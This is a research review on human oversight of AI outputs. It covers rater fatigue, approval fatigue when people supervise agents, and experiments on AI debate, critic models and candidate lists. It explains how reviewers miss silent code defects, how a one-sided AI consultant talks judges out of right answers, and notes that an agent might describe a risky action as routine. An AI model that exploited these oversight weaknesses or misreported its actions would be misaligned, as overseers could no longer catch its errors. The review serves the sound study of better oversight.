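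In the other dataset, PRISM, some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One person scored a simple greeting and its reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases, but they had picked them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases don't show how common this inconsistency is.

The more consistent half of raters in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A company that drops inconsistent raters as routine data cleaning could make its data substantially stricter without intending to.

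Part of the link may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and will look both strict and reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure fatigue, so the finding doesn't show that tired raters become more permissive. They argue that inattention cannot fully explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. But people can pass occasional checks and still lose focus between them, so fatigue remains a possible explanation.

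### Divided attention and supervising agents

Mitchell and colleagues review research linking *automation bias*, or over-reliance on automated systems, to mental overload, which encourages people to use rules of thumb. For example, a reviewer might assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. People who supervise an AI agent may also have to approve one step after another and gradually stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They base their argument on earlier research and did not measure how much a second task worsens people's judgment.

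Thomas and colleagues analysed more than 300 million small tasks from the real work of Bing's judges. More than half of the judges worked on more than one kind of task within any twelve-minute window. Accuracy on items with known answers was about 0.3% lower for each additional kind of task a judge worked on in a day. Thomas and colleagues do not claim that switching caused this. Judges may switch because they are doing badly, or because Microsoft has blocked them from a task.

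*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of people supervising an agent. It began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used an agent to complete six programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that the supplied checks caught, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

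People fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. Of the 43 solutions that still had the defect and had a confidence rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore have revealed few of the failures. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught.

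People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect also had to fix it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led the others to find it. Successful reviewers spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for the rest, and may have been reading or thinking. Software that flags idle keyboards as neglect could penalise the people who are checking most carefully.

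A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but it needs to be tested in a larger study.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows how much people can miss while supervising a single agent with no second task. Someone who supervises several agents, or answers messages in between, could well miss more. The interviews suggest that people do divide their attention this way, but don't show how many more defects they miss as a result.

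### Session length and breaks

The evidence doesn't support one maximum session length for rating AI outputs. The half-hour limit from Mackworth's clock experiments would be a cautious starting point for watching an agent that rarely fails. Pairwise rating gives people more to do and lets them set more of the pace, so longer sessions may be safe. A company can test this by placing outputs with known flaws at random points in the shift and comparing the share raters catch early and late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, it would need roughly 300 flawed items at each end of the shift, which it can pool across raters, and more if a few raters supply most of the judgements.

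Short sessions have a drawback because people need time to settle in. If the first label influences about ten more, that affects roughly a fifth of a 50-item session but only a twentieth of a 200-item one. The mammogram readers also raised more false alarms after each break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting such experts work uninterrupted for as long as they choose. For raters, this makes sense only if their pay doesn't give them a reason to continue. Someone paid by the item loses money by stopping, so breaks should be paid.

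Breaks help in many laboratory vigilance tasks. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The Swedish nurses' ratings did not change after breaks, but the nurses were talking to patients, which may be less monotonous than watching a clock.

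Feedback is another option, and Mackworth found that it helped. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports that the benefit depends on people's cognitive ability. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone received the results, so practice could explain the improvement equally well. Feedback also requires items with known answers, and raters may learn to recognise these planted items.

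Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between jobs. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026), a column based largely on practitioners' opinions, recommends the same. The Bing results are a reason to rotate in long blocks. A rater who changes task after an hour gets some variety without having to recall a different set of guidelines every few minutes.

### Order and repeated items

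Randomising the order of the queue spreads the effects of fatigue across the items, though it doesn't make raters less tired. In the example with tilted labels, suppose every rater sees the same pair of answers in the last third of the shift. The company records a 45% preference for the correct answer, and the reward model learns to favour the wrong one. If each rater gets a different random order, the expected preference for the correct answer is 62%, which is still a majority.

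The same reasoning applies to layout. In one Bing comparison, 32% of untrained judges preferred a page with a garish green background when it was on the left, but only 21% did when it was on the right. If tired raters pick the left answer, showing the correct one on each side equally often turns that habit into random noise. Outputs from the models being compared should also go into the same queue at the same time, so that one model isn't rated mostly at night.

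When items share a long document or a difficult topic, randomising their order means raters must keep learning a new context. A compromise is to keep related items together and shuffle the groups.

When two people judge every item, they can work in opposite orders. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* explains that if both readers tire at the same point in a batch, they may miss the same cancer. The resulting trial, which supplied the data for Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, found no benefit from reversing the order, which fits their later finding that detection did not decline. But reversal takes almost no extra effort and could still help with queues where raters do tire.

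To check whether raters change their minds, a company could show each rater a few items both early and late in a shift, ideally with the order of the two answers swapped. Each repeat takes the place of a new item, and raters may remember their first judgement. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which people judging documents for relevance gave near-identical copies different labels 15–24% of the time. Because some disagreement is normal, the useful comparison is between repeats within the first hour and repeats several hours apart.

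Repeated items can't reveal that a rater makes the same mistake every time. Someone who always prefers the more fluent savings answer will look perfectly consistent. A queue also needs some items with known answers, including pairs in which the worse answer is more polished.

### Spending attention where errors cost most

Checking every output equally is often impractical. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses, but some also favoured answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The workshops did not establish which approach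 catches the most errors.

The harm done by different errors is a better guide to planning a review queue than what reviewers enjoy. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, of which 180 are easy to undo and 20 could delete data or spend money. One in twenty of each kind is flawed, and approving a flawed action does 1 unit of harm if the action is easy to undo and 50 if it isn't.

| Reviewer's attention | Flaws caught, easy to undo | Flaws caught, hard to undo | Flaws missed | Expected loss |
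|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 60% | 60% | 4.0 | 23.6 |
| Focused on costly actions | 40% | 80% | 5.6 | 15.4 |

The focused reviewer misses more flaws but does less harm. A manager who counted only the flaws missed would prefer the wrong policy.

For live approvals, high-stakes actions should come when reviewers are alert and have nothing else open, and the agent should ask for fewer trivial approvals in between. For preference labels, each kind of item should be spread across the day, because if one kind always came at the best time, differences in working conditions would affect the data.

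Focusing on dangerous actions also depends on knowing in advance which ones they are. An agent might describe a risky change as routine, or a small error might lead to a large one several steps later. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the apparently harmless actions as fully as the dangerous ones. If reviewers find serious flaws in the sample, the rule for sorting actions needs to change.

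## Giving the judge opposing arguments

Longer time limits and better-planned shifts give judges more chance to think of alternatives themselves, while debate presents them with one. In the savings example, one AI system would argue that the answer is 17 years and another that it is 12, so a rater who had never suspected simple interest would read about it in the second system's argument.

In the support formula, the opposing argument raises the second term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer of 17 years has a support of 6 and the rater's only doubt, a vague one, has a support of 1. The rater puts the probability that 17 is right at 6/7, or 86%. If the second debater replaces the vague doubt with a case for 12 years that has a support of 6, the probability drops to 6/12, or 50%. HyGene predicts a further benefit, because the possibilities people have in mind guide what they check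 next. A rater who is torn between 12 and 17 has a reason to check the arithmetic with a calculator.

Naming an alternative may not be enough. In the diner experiments, reminding people of another dish did not significantly change the probabilities they gave. A debater also gives reasons for the rival answer and attacks the first one, but the judge still has to take in those arguments.

### What debate leaves out

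Suppose one debater defends 17 years and the other 14, when the right answer is 12. The judge can only pick the less wrong of the two. Or suppose one answer has a support of 4, the other 2, and "neither" 4. A judge who forgets that both answers could be wrong gives the first a probability of 4/6, or 67%, when it should be 4/10, or 40%.

The main experiments on debate with human judges avoid this problem by design. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions with four options and kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so judges could assume that one side was right. A company that sets two AI answers against each other can't guarantee this, so its judges need a way to answer "neither" or "both have a point". In the savings question, 17 years would be correct for a saver who withdrew the interest,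 but a judge told to name a winner cannot record that.

In the form of debate used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge decides whether a single proposed answer is correct, and the critic can agree with it or not. This avoids part of the problem, because the judge can reject the answer without having to accept another answer in its place.

### Early results with human judges

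Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debating team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 6,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted from it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, and ran each with human experts and with GPT-4.

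Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions and a stronger model in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and selected the model's most persuasive arguments. Judges who saw no arguments got 60% right.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% |

GPT-4 made consultancy easy for judges more than it showed debate to be useless, because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, deceived their judges 40% of the time. The GPT-4 result is therefore a poor guide to systems that argue better.

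Judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies saw both possible answers on the screen but heard an argument for only one, and debate added someone to argue for the other. Debate might add more for a rater who sees only one AI answer and isn't shown the alternative, but the experiment didn't test this.

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges went wrong in about 24 of the human debates. In 46% of these failures, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it, which shows that a judge can be shown the decisive alternative and still not weigh it.

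In 25% of the failures, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The researchers suggest requiring at least two rounds. But that is only about six debates, and the researchers don't report how often judges who stopped after one round were right, so early stopping may not have caused the failures.

Those judges had a reason to stop, because each extra round lowered their score. The penalty was small, about the same as putting 70% on the correct answer instead of 72.5%. Even so, the average judge in human consultancy or either AI protocol would have scored better by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping there. The average judge did better than that only in human debate, which also took fewer rounds than human consultancy (2.7 on average, compared with 4.0).

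Both experiments hid the story from the judge, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing out evidence, and less by making people consider a rival answer. Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave AI judges little or no advantage over answering directly when nothing was hidden from them. In the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, human judges could search the story themselves, and arguments didn't help. Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

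### When the AI is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time tests human judges harshly, but few AI products are wrong that often. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people with an AI model that answered three in four questions correctly. The 192 online participants in their first study knew only that the model was correct most of the time.

Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers had asked the model each question beforehand, and arranged the sets so that it was wrong on exactly one of the four. For each question, participants did the following:

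1. They gave an answer of their own and a probability that it was right.
2. Half of them read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The other half skipped this step.
3. They questioned the model for as long as they liked.
4. They gave a final answer and probability.

The median time was about seven minutes per question.

| | Read both arguments | Read neither |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
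| Final answers correct | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Someone who started out 50% sure of the model's answer and moved by the average amount would end up 74% sure after reading both arguments, and 83% sure without them. One would expect this if the arguments kept people comparing the model's answer with an alternative.

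It did not make people significantly more accurate overall. Participants across both groups got 71% right, while the model got 75% right when asked directly, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Telling some of them they could earn a bonus made no significant difference either.

In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong. The analysis used one question per person, and the paper shows the size of the effect only in a graph. If the whole four-point difference in accuracy came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, the gain on those questions would be roughly 16 points.

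Such a gain can be hard to see in an overall average. Suppose opposing arguments raise judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points when the AI is wrong and change nothing when it is right. Overall accuracy then rises by 8 points if the AI is wrong half the time, as in consultancy, by 4 points if it is wrong a quarter of the time, and by 0.8 points if it is wrong one time in twenty. In the last case, losing a single point of accuracy on the answers the AI gets right would cancel the gain. Some loss is plausible, because when Kenton and colleagues let a model choose which answer to defend, debate made AI judges much better at spotting its wrong choices but a bit worse at accepting its right ones. Recchia and colleagues did not see a similar loss among their human judges.

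I suspect this explains much of the apparent conflict between their result and the earlier ones. Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, as it can with time limits.

The worst result for the two-sided arguments is their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to people who hadn't read the arguments trusting the model more, since the model was usually right, but that can't be the full explanation. If everyone had started at 50% and moved by their group's average, people who read both arguments would have ended at 74% and those who read neither at 83%. The first group would then have scored slightly better (0.188 against 0.194, on the simplest version of the score), because 74% is closer to the model's true success rate. Perhaps the arguments affected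 people very unevenly, and some became doubtful of answers that were right.

Rushed judges don't explain these results. The researchers excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question, though they think even seven minutes may have been too short.

### Being talked out of the right answer

Two later experiments recorded people's answers before and after, which makes it possible to see whose minds debate changes.

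Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about. For example, a participant might have to decide whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unviable. The correct answer was the ban. Each participant chose one of the two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Each AI debater had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to hold readers' attention.

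For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged specific claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
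| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant, but it overstates the benefit because those judges happened to start well below the accuracy of random guessing and so had more errors to correct. Their final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups of 92 and 80 people.

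The changes of mind are more informative. The next table, which I calculated from the two papers' figures, separates people who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro: right at first, wrong at the end | 11% | 44% |
| Carro: wrong at first, right at the end | 35% | 41% |
| Rahman: right at first, wrong at the end | 15% | 31% |
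| Rahman: wrong at first, right at the end | 45% | 46% |

In both experiments, people who began with the wrong answer were about as likely to correct it after hearing a single consultant as after hearing a debate. But many people who began with the right answer abandoned it after hearing a consultant, while few did after a debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who were right changed their answer about half the time when the consultant argued against them.

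Much of debate's advantage over consultancy seems to come from undoing the harm of a one-sided adviser, who gives the judge reasons for only one answer. A rater who has worked out that the savings take 12 years to double could start to doubt the calculation after reading a confident defence of 17. A second debater arguing for 12 would remind the rater of the reasons for that answer.

Hearing from only one AI seems especially risky for people who are unsure of themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in conversations with one AI, people with low confidence found false claims as persuasive as true ones. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth.

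Consultancy also made people surer without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancies and from 58 to 68 in debates, where accuracy also rose. Rahman and colleagues report a better Brier score for debate (0.231) than for consultancy (0.335), the reverse of what Recchia and colleagues found. The consultant in Rahman and colleagues' study was wrong half the time, so trusting it often led to wrong judgments, whereas the model in Recchia and colleagues' study usually deserved some trust.

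Both experiments warrant caution. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them. Rahman and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate of 15.2 points among people with mainstream views, but the 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant. Sceptics improved somewhat under both protocols.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes, either equally or weighted by confidence.

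| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting was the most accurate of the arrangements tried with people. But its lead over a simple majority was only two groups out of 72, so this evidence gives a company little reason to choose one over the other. The groups were also formed afterwards, from people who had judged alone.

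The gain of nearly 20 points looks larger than the gain for individuals partly because majority voting can amplify a change in accuracy. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). When p rises from 45% to 60%, the majority's accuracy rises from 43% to 65%, so a 15-point gain for individuals becomes a 22-point gain for the group. Voting makes a group more accurate than its members when they tend to be right, and less accurate when they tend to be wrong. If three raters all lean towards the more fluent but wrong savings answer, their majority will choose it more often than a single rater would.

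In another condition, people who had read a debate discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Independent votes take less time and were at least as accurate.

Extra judges would cost less if they were called on only when the first judge is unsure. People's confidence after a debate was some guide to whether they were right. Among Carro and colleagues' judges, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75. Khan and colleagues got 94% accuracy by keeping only the verdicts with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the total. Confidence after a consultancy would be a much worse guide, because it rose while accuracy did not.

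### AI models as judges

AI judges are a cheap substitute for human judges, but results so far don't transfer well between the two. Carro and colleagues had both people and several language models judge their debates.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

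The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant, but the one for Gemma was. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did, and a debate could argue them out of more correct beliefs. Panels didn't reliably help the models either. Three copies of the same model that had to reach a consensus did worse after discussing the debate than before.

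*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains more fully why results with AI judges vary. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote.

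In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to read. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the disagreement instead of working out who was right. A tired person might do the same with a debate, but that is a guess. The paper's advice to measure both skills in advance is useful for human judges too. The critic and the judges can mark the same answers separately to show whether the critic is better.

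Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. Models told to adopt the background and beliefs of a human participant got up to 78.5% right after debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same model without a persona. The model without a persona was about as accurate as people but often judged differently, giving the same verdict as the person who had read the same debate 68% of the time. Given the two accuracies, this implies that the model was also wrong in a little under half of the cases that people got wrong, compared with about 30% if its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs. A trial that used only that judge would therefore have missed more than half of the people's mistakes.

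A company that plans to use human judges can run a cheap trial with AI judges to find debates that are confusing or badly formatted. The trial can't show that debate will help the human judges.

### When to choose debate, and how long to make it

Debate suits a choice between two definite answers when the judge can't check them without help but the debaters can point to evidence the judge can check, such as a quotation from a contract or a line of code that fails on a particular input. The judge should be able to reject both answers, and should not know which one the AI system itself prefers, because the judge may then defer to it.

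Debate is a poor choice when there is no natural rival answer, because someone would have to invent one for the second debater to defend. It is also of limited use as a routine step for a system that is nearly always right. A company could reserve debate for items where a mistake would be expensive, or where two runs of the system have produced different answers. In the second case, the runs supply the two sides, although both could be wrong.

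Judges must also be able to look past how a case is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation alone moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

The evidence on how long debates should be is mixed. With AI judges, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. Letting human judges question the debaters didn't help in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But in Michael and colleagues' study, a few human judges stopped after one round and got it wrong. A single round also leaves any false claim in the second debater's opening unanswered.

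Carro and colleagues' debates were at most 600 words long, which takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words, or nearly four minutes, and got higher accuracy, but on different questions and with trained judges. I would start with 600 words, in three short turns per side, because people improved with debates of that length. A pilot could then compare this format with a 400-word debate, with an opening and one reply per side, which would take less than two minutes to read.

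The time limit has to increase with the length of the arguments. Reading a 600-word debate and the two savings answers takes nearly six minutes, so a rater with two minutes might well see only one side of the argument. All the judges in these experiments had time to read what they were given, so the results can't show whether debate helps a strained judge more than a rested one. If the time limit can't be extended, a short critique is a safer choice than a debate.

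## Giving the judge critiques, lists and prompts

Unlike a debate, a critique doesn't require anyone to defend a rival answer. Critics can therefore assess a plan or an essay that has no natural opposite, and can show that two competing answers are both wrong.

In the support formula, the judge can count each flaw a critic names as another alternative, which makes the answer seem less likely to be sound.

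The drawback is that nobody answers the critic. In a debate, the other side has a strong incentive to expose false claims. A judge who gets a critique must find the critic's false claims alone and also notice whatever the critic left out.

### What the first AI critics achieved

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to find every flaw they could in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. Some people also saw up to eight critiques from a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. There was no time limit.

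People with this help listed about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the AI-written summaries, compared with 54% for people without help, and gave AI-written summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. To check that the extra flaws were real, the researchers asked some writers to produce misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The writers then judged the criticisms of their own summaries. The last row below is calculated from the two above it.

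| Misleading summaries | No help | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

People made more criticisms, and the share that were false hardly changed, so they also made more false ones. Even with help, they missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

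In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, so they would know what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent around 50 minutes on each program.

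Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time on programs with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself. When contractors started from a CriticGPT critique and edited it, reviewers preferred the result to an unaided contractor's critique 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) described this as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time, and announced that the company was starting to use such critics in its rating work. The 60% measures which critique reviewers preferred, with 50% meaning no difference, so it is weak evidence of how often assisted raters reach the right verdict.

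McAleese and colleagues also measured verdicts directly in a smaller experiment. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem worked, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques did not significantly help. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many attempts to get a working solution but gave the critic only one try at each solution.

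### False criticisms

CriticGPT's critiques also contained many more imaginary problems and nitpicks than the contractors' own, and critiques that contractors had edited fell in between. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. A developer can adjust this balance, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training.

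The right setting depends on how often the outputs are flawed. Suppose a critic points out the flaw in 80% of flawed outputs and invents one in 20% of sound outputs. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, the critic produces 400 true critiques and 100 false ones, so 80% are true. If only 50 are flawed, it produces 40 true critiques and 190 false ones, so only 17% are true. Raters who discover this may reasonably stop reading the critiques. Both sets of programs in the main CriticGPT comparisons contained known bugs, so a company whose AI system is usually right should measure the rate of false criticisms again on its own outputs.

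The same caution applies to a result from McAleese and colleagues, who ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed that the answer was substantially worse in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The 24% covers only the answers the critic had picked out, which were probably worse to begin with, so the fourfold difference doesn't by itself show how much the critiques helped.

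A false criticism takes up the judge's time even when the judge recognizes that it is false. If Dasgupta and colleagues' sampling model is right, a far-fetched criticism could also make the judge more confident that the answer is sound.

### Flaws missing from the list

The main danger of a critique is that the judge treats it as complete. The judge then considers only what the critique lists and overlooks any flaw the critic missed.

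In the classic experiment on this, from 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version missing three branches.

| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree |
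|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | – |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | – |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Vandalism | 5% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The figure for "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47% in the shortened tree, because that category now had to cover the three missing branches, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches, although they must have known that ignition systems fail.

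A person who used the shortened tree to rule out the battery, the fuel system and the engine would think they had excluded 86% of the possible causes, but by the full tree's figures they would have excluded 53%. A judge who checks three listed criticisms and finds them all false could become overconfident in the same way.

The experiment applies only partly to judging AI outputs. Participants estimated frequencies for cars in general and had no car to inspect, whereas a judge has the output and might notice the missing flaw while reading it. The psychologists Hirt and Castellan also suggested in 1988 that people may have moved some missing causes to the remaining branches, such as by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. That would be fairly harmless in a critique, because a judge who files a wrong interest rate under "bad arithmetic" has still noticed it.

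Radiologists have studied a related mistake called *satisfaction of search*, in which a reader who finds one abnormality in a scan becomes more likely to miss another. Around 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays and found that radiologists then missed more of the abnormalities that were already there. Eye-tracking studies showed that readers often looked straight at the abnormality they failed to report, so many of the misses can't be explained by readers ending their search early, as the name suggests. When Berbaum's group repeated the experiment in 2015, the added nodules made readers report fewer other abnormalities, both real and imaginary. This resembles the stricter criterion that can develop during long watches more than a loss of skill.

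When a critique points out a flaw serious enough to reject an answer, missing a second flaw doesn't change the verdict. It matters more when the judge is listing flaws for someone to fix, or when the first flaw is trivial. A judge who has dealt with a complaint about wording may feel that they have already checked the answer. However, the radiologists found the nodule themselves, and a flaw pointed out by a critic might affect people differently.

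The same problem may also appear in the critique studies. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people shown AI criticisms adopted about as many of them as unaided people wrote in total. Their total was only about 50% higher, so they must have written roughly half as many criticisms of their own as unaided people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often kept or deleted its comments but less often added new ones. Neither finding proves that the critiques narrowed what people considered, because the list may have saved them from writing down points they would have made anyway. A stronger test would compare how often people with and without a list find a flaw that isn't on it.

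### Lists of possible answers

Recent experiments have tested a simpler kind of list, in which the AI system supplies several candidate answers and the judge chooses. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting unsafe plans and lies by AI systems. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the AI's confidence so that people would not just pick the answer it was most confident in.

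The list barely changed the accuracy of majority votes of three raters, which was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with the list. It raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on items the AI got right, but lowered it from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the AI got wrong. Raters' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%.

People sometimes passed over the correct answer even when it was on the list. When the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on lie-detection items and 16% of the time on items about which of two replies a person had preferred. Picking at random from three candidates would have given 33%. Raters couldn't see the ranking, so they probably favoured the AI's wrong first choice for the same reasons the AI did, or because it came with the best argument.

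Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the raters could explain some of the drop. The AI also had web search when the researchers measured its accuracy on some factual questions, but not when it wrote the candidates. This is still the closest test so far of giving human judges a list of alternatives to an AI's answer, and the list did not make them better at catching its mistakes.

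An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had a milder result. It showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Shuffling the order, as Shi and colleagues did, stops this habit from always favouring the AI's first choice, but it doesn't make people compare the two.

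Xu and colleagues also found a clear case of a missing branch. They had the model break each question into smaller ones, answer those it was sure of and pass the rest to a person. This helped with some factual questions but made no difference on any of the three sets of questions about deception. In one type of item, the judge had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The model wrote smaller questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about the suspicious behaviour. If hurried people also tend to overlook dishonesty as an explanation, as the experiments on default possibilities suggest they might, a list like this would leave out the possibility they most need to be reminded of.

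### Evidence and questions to research

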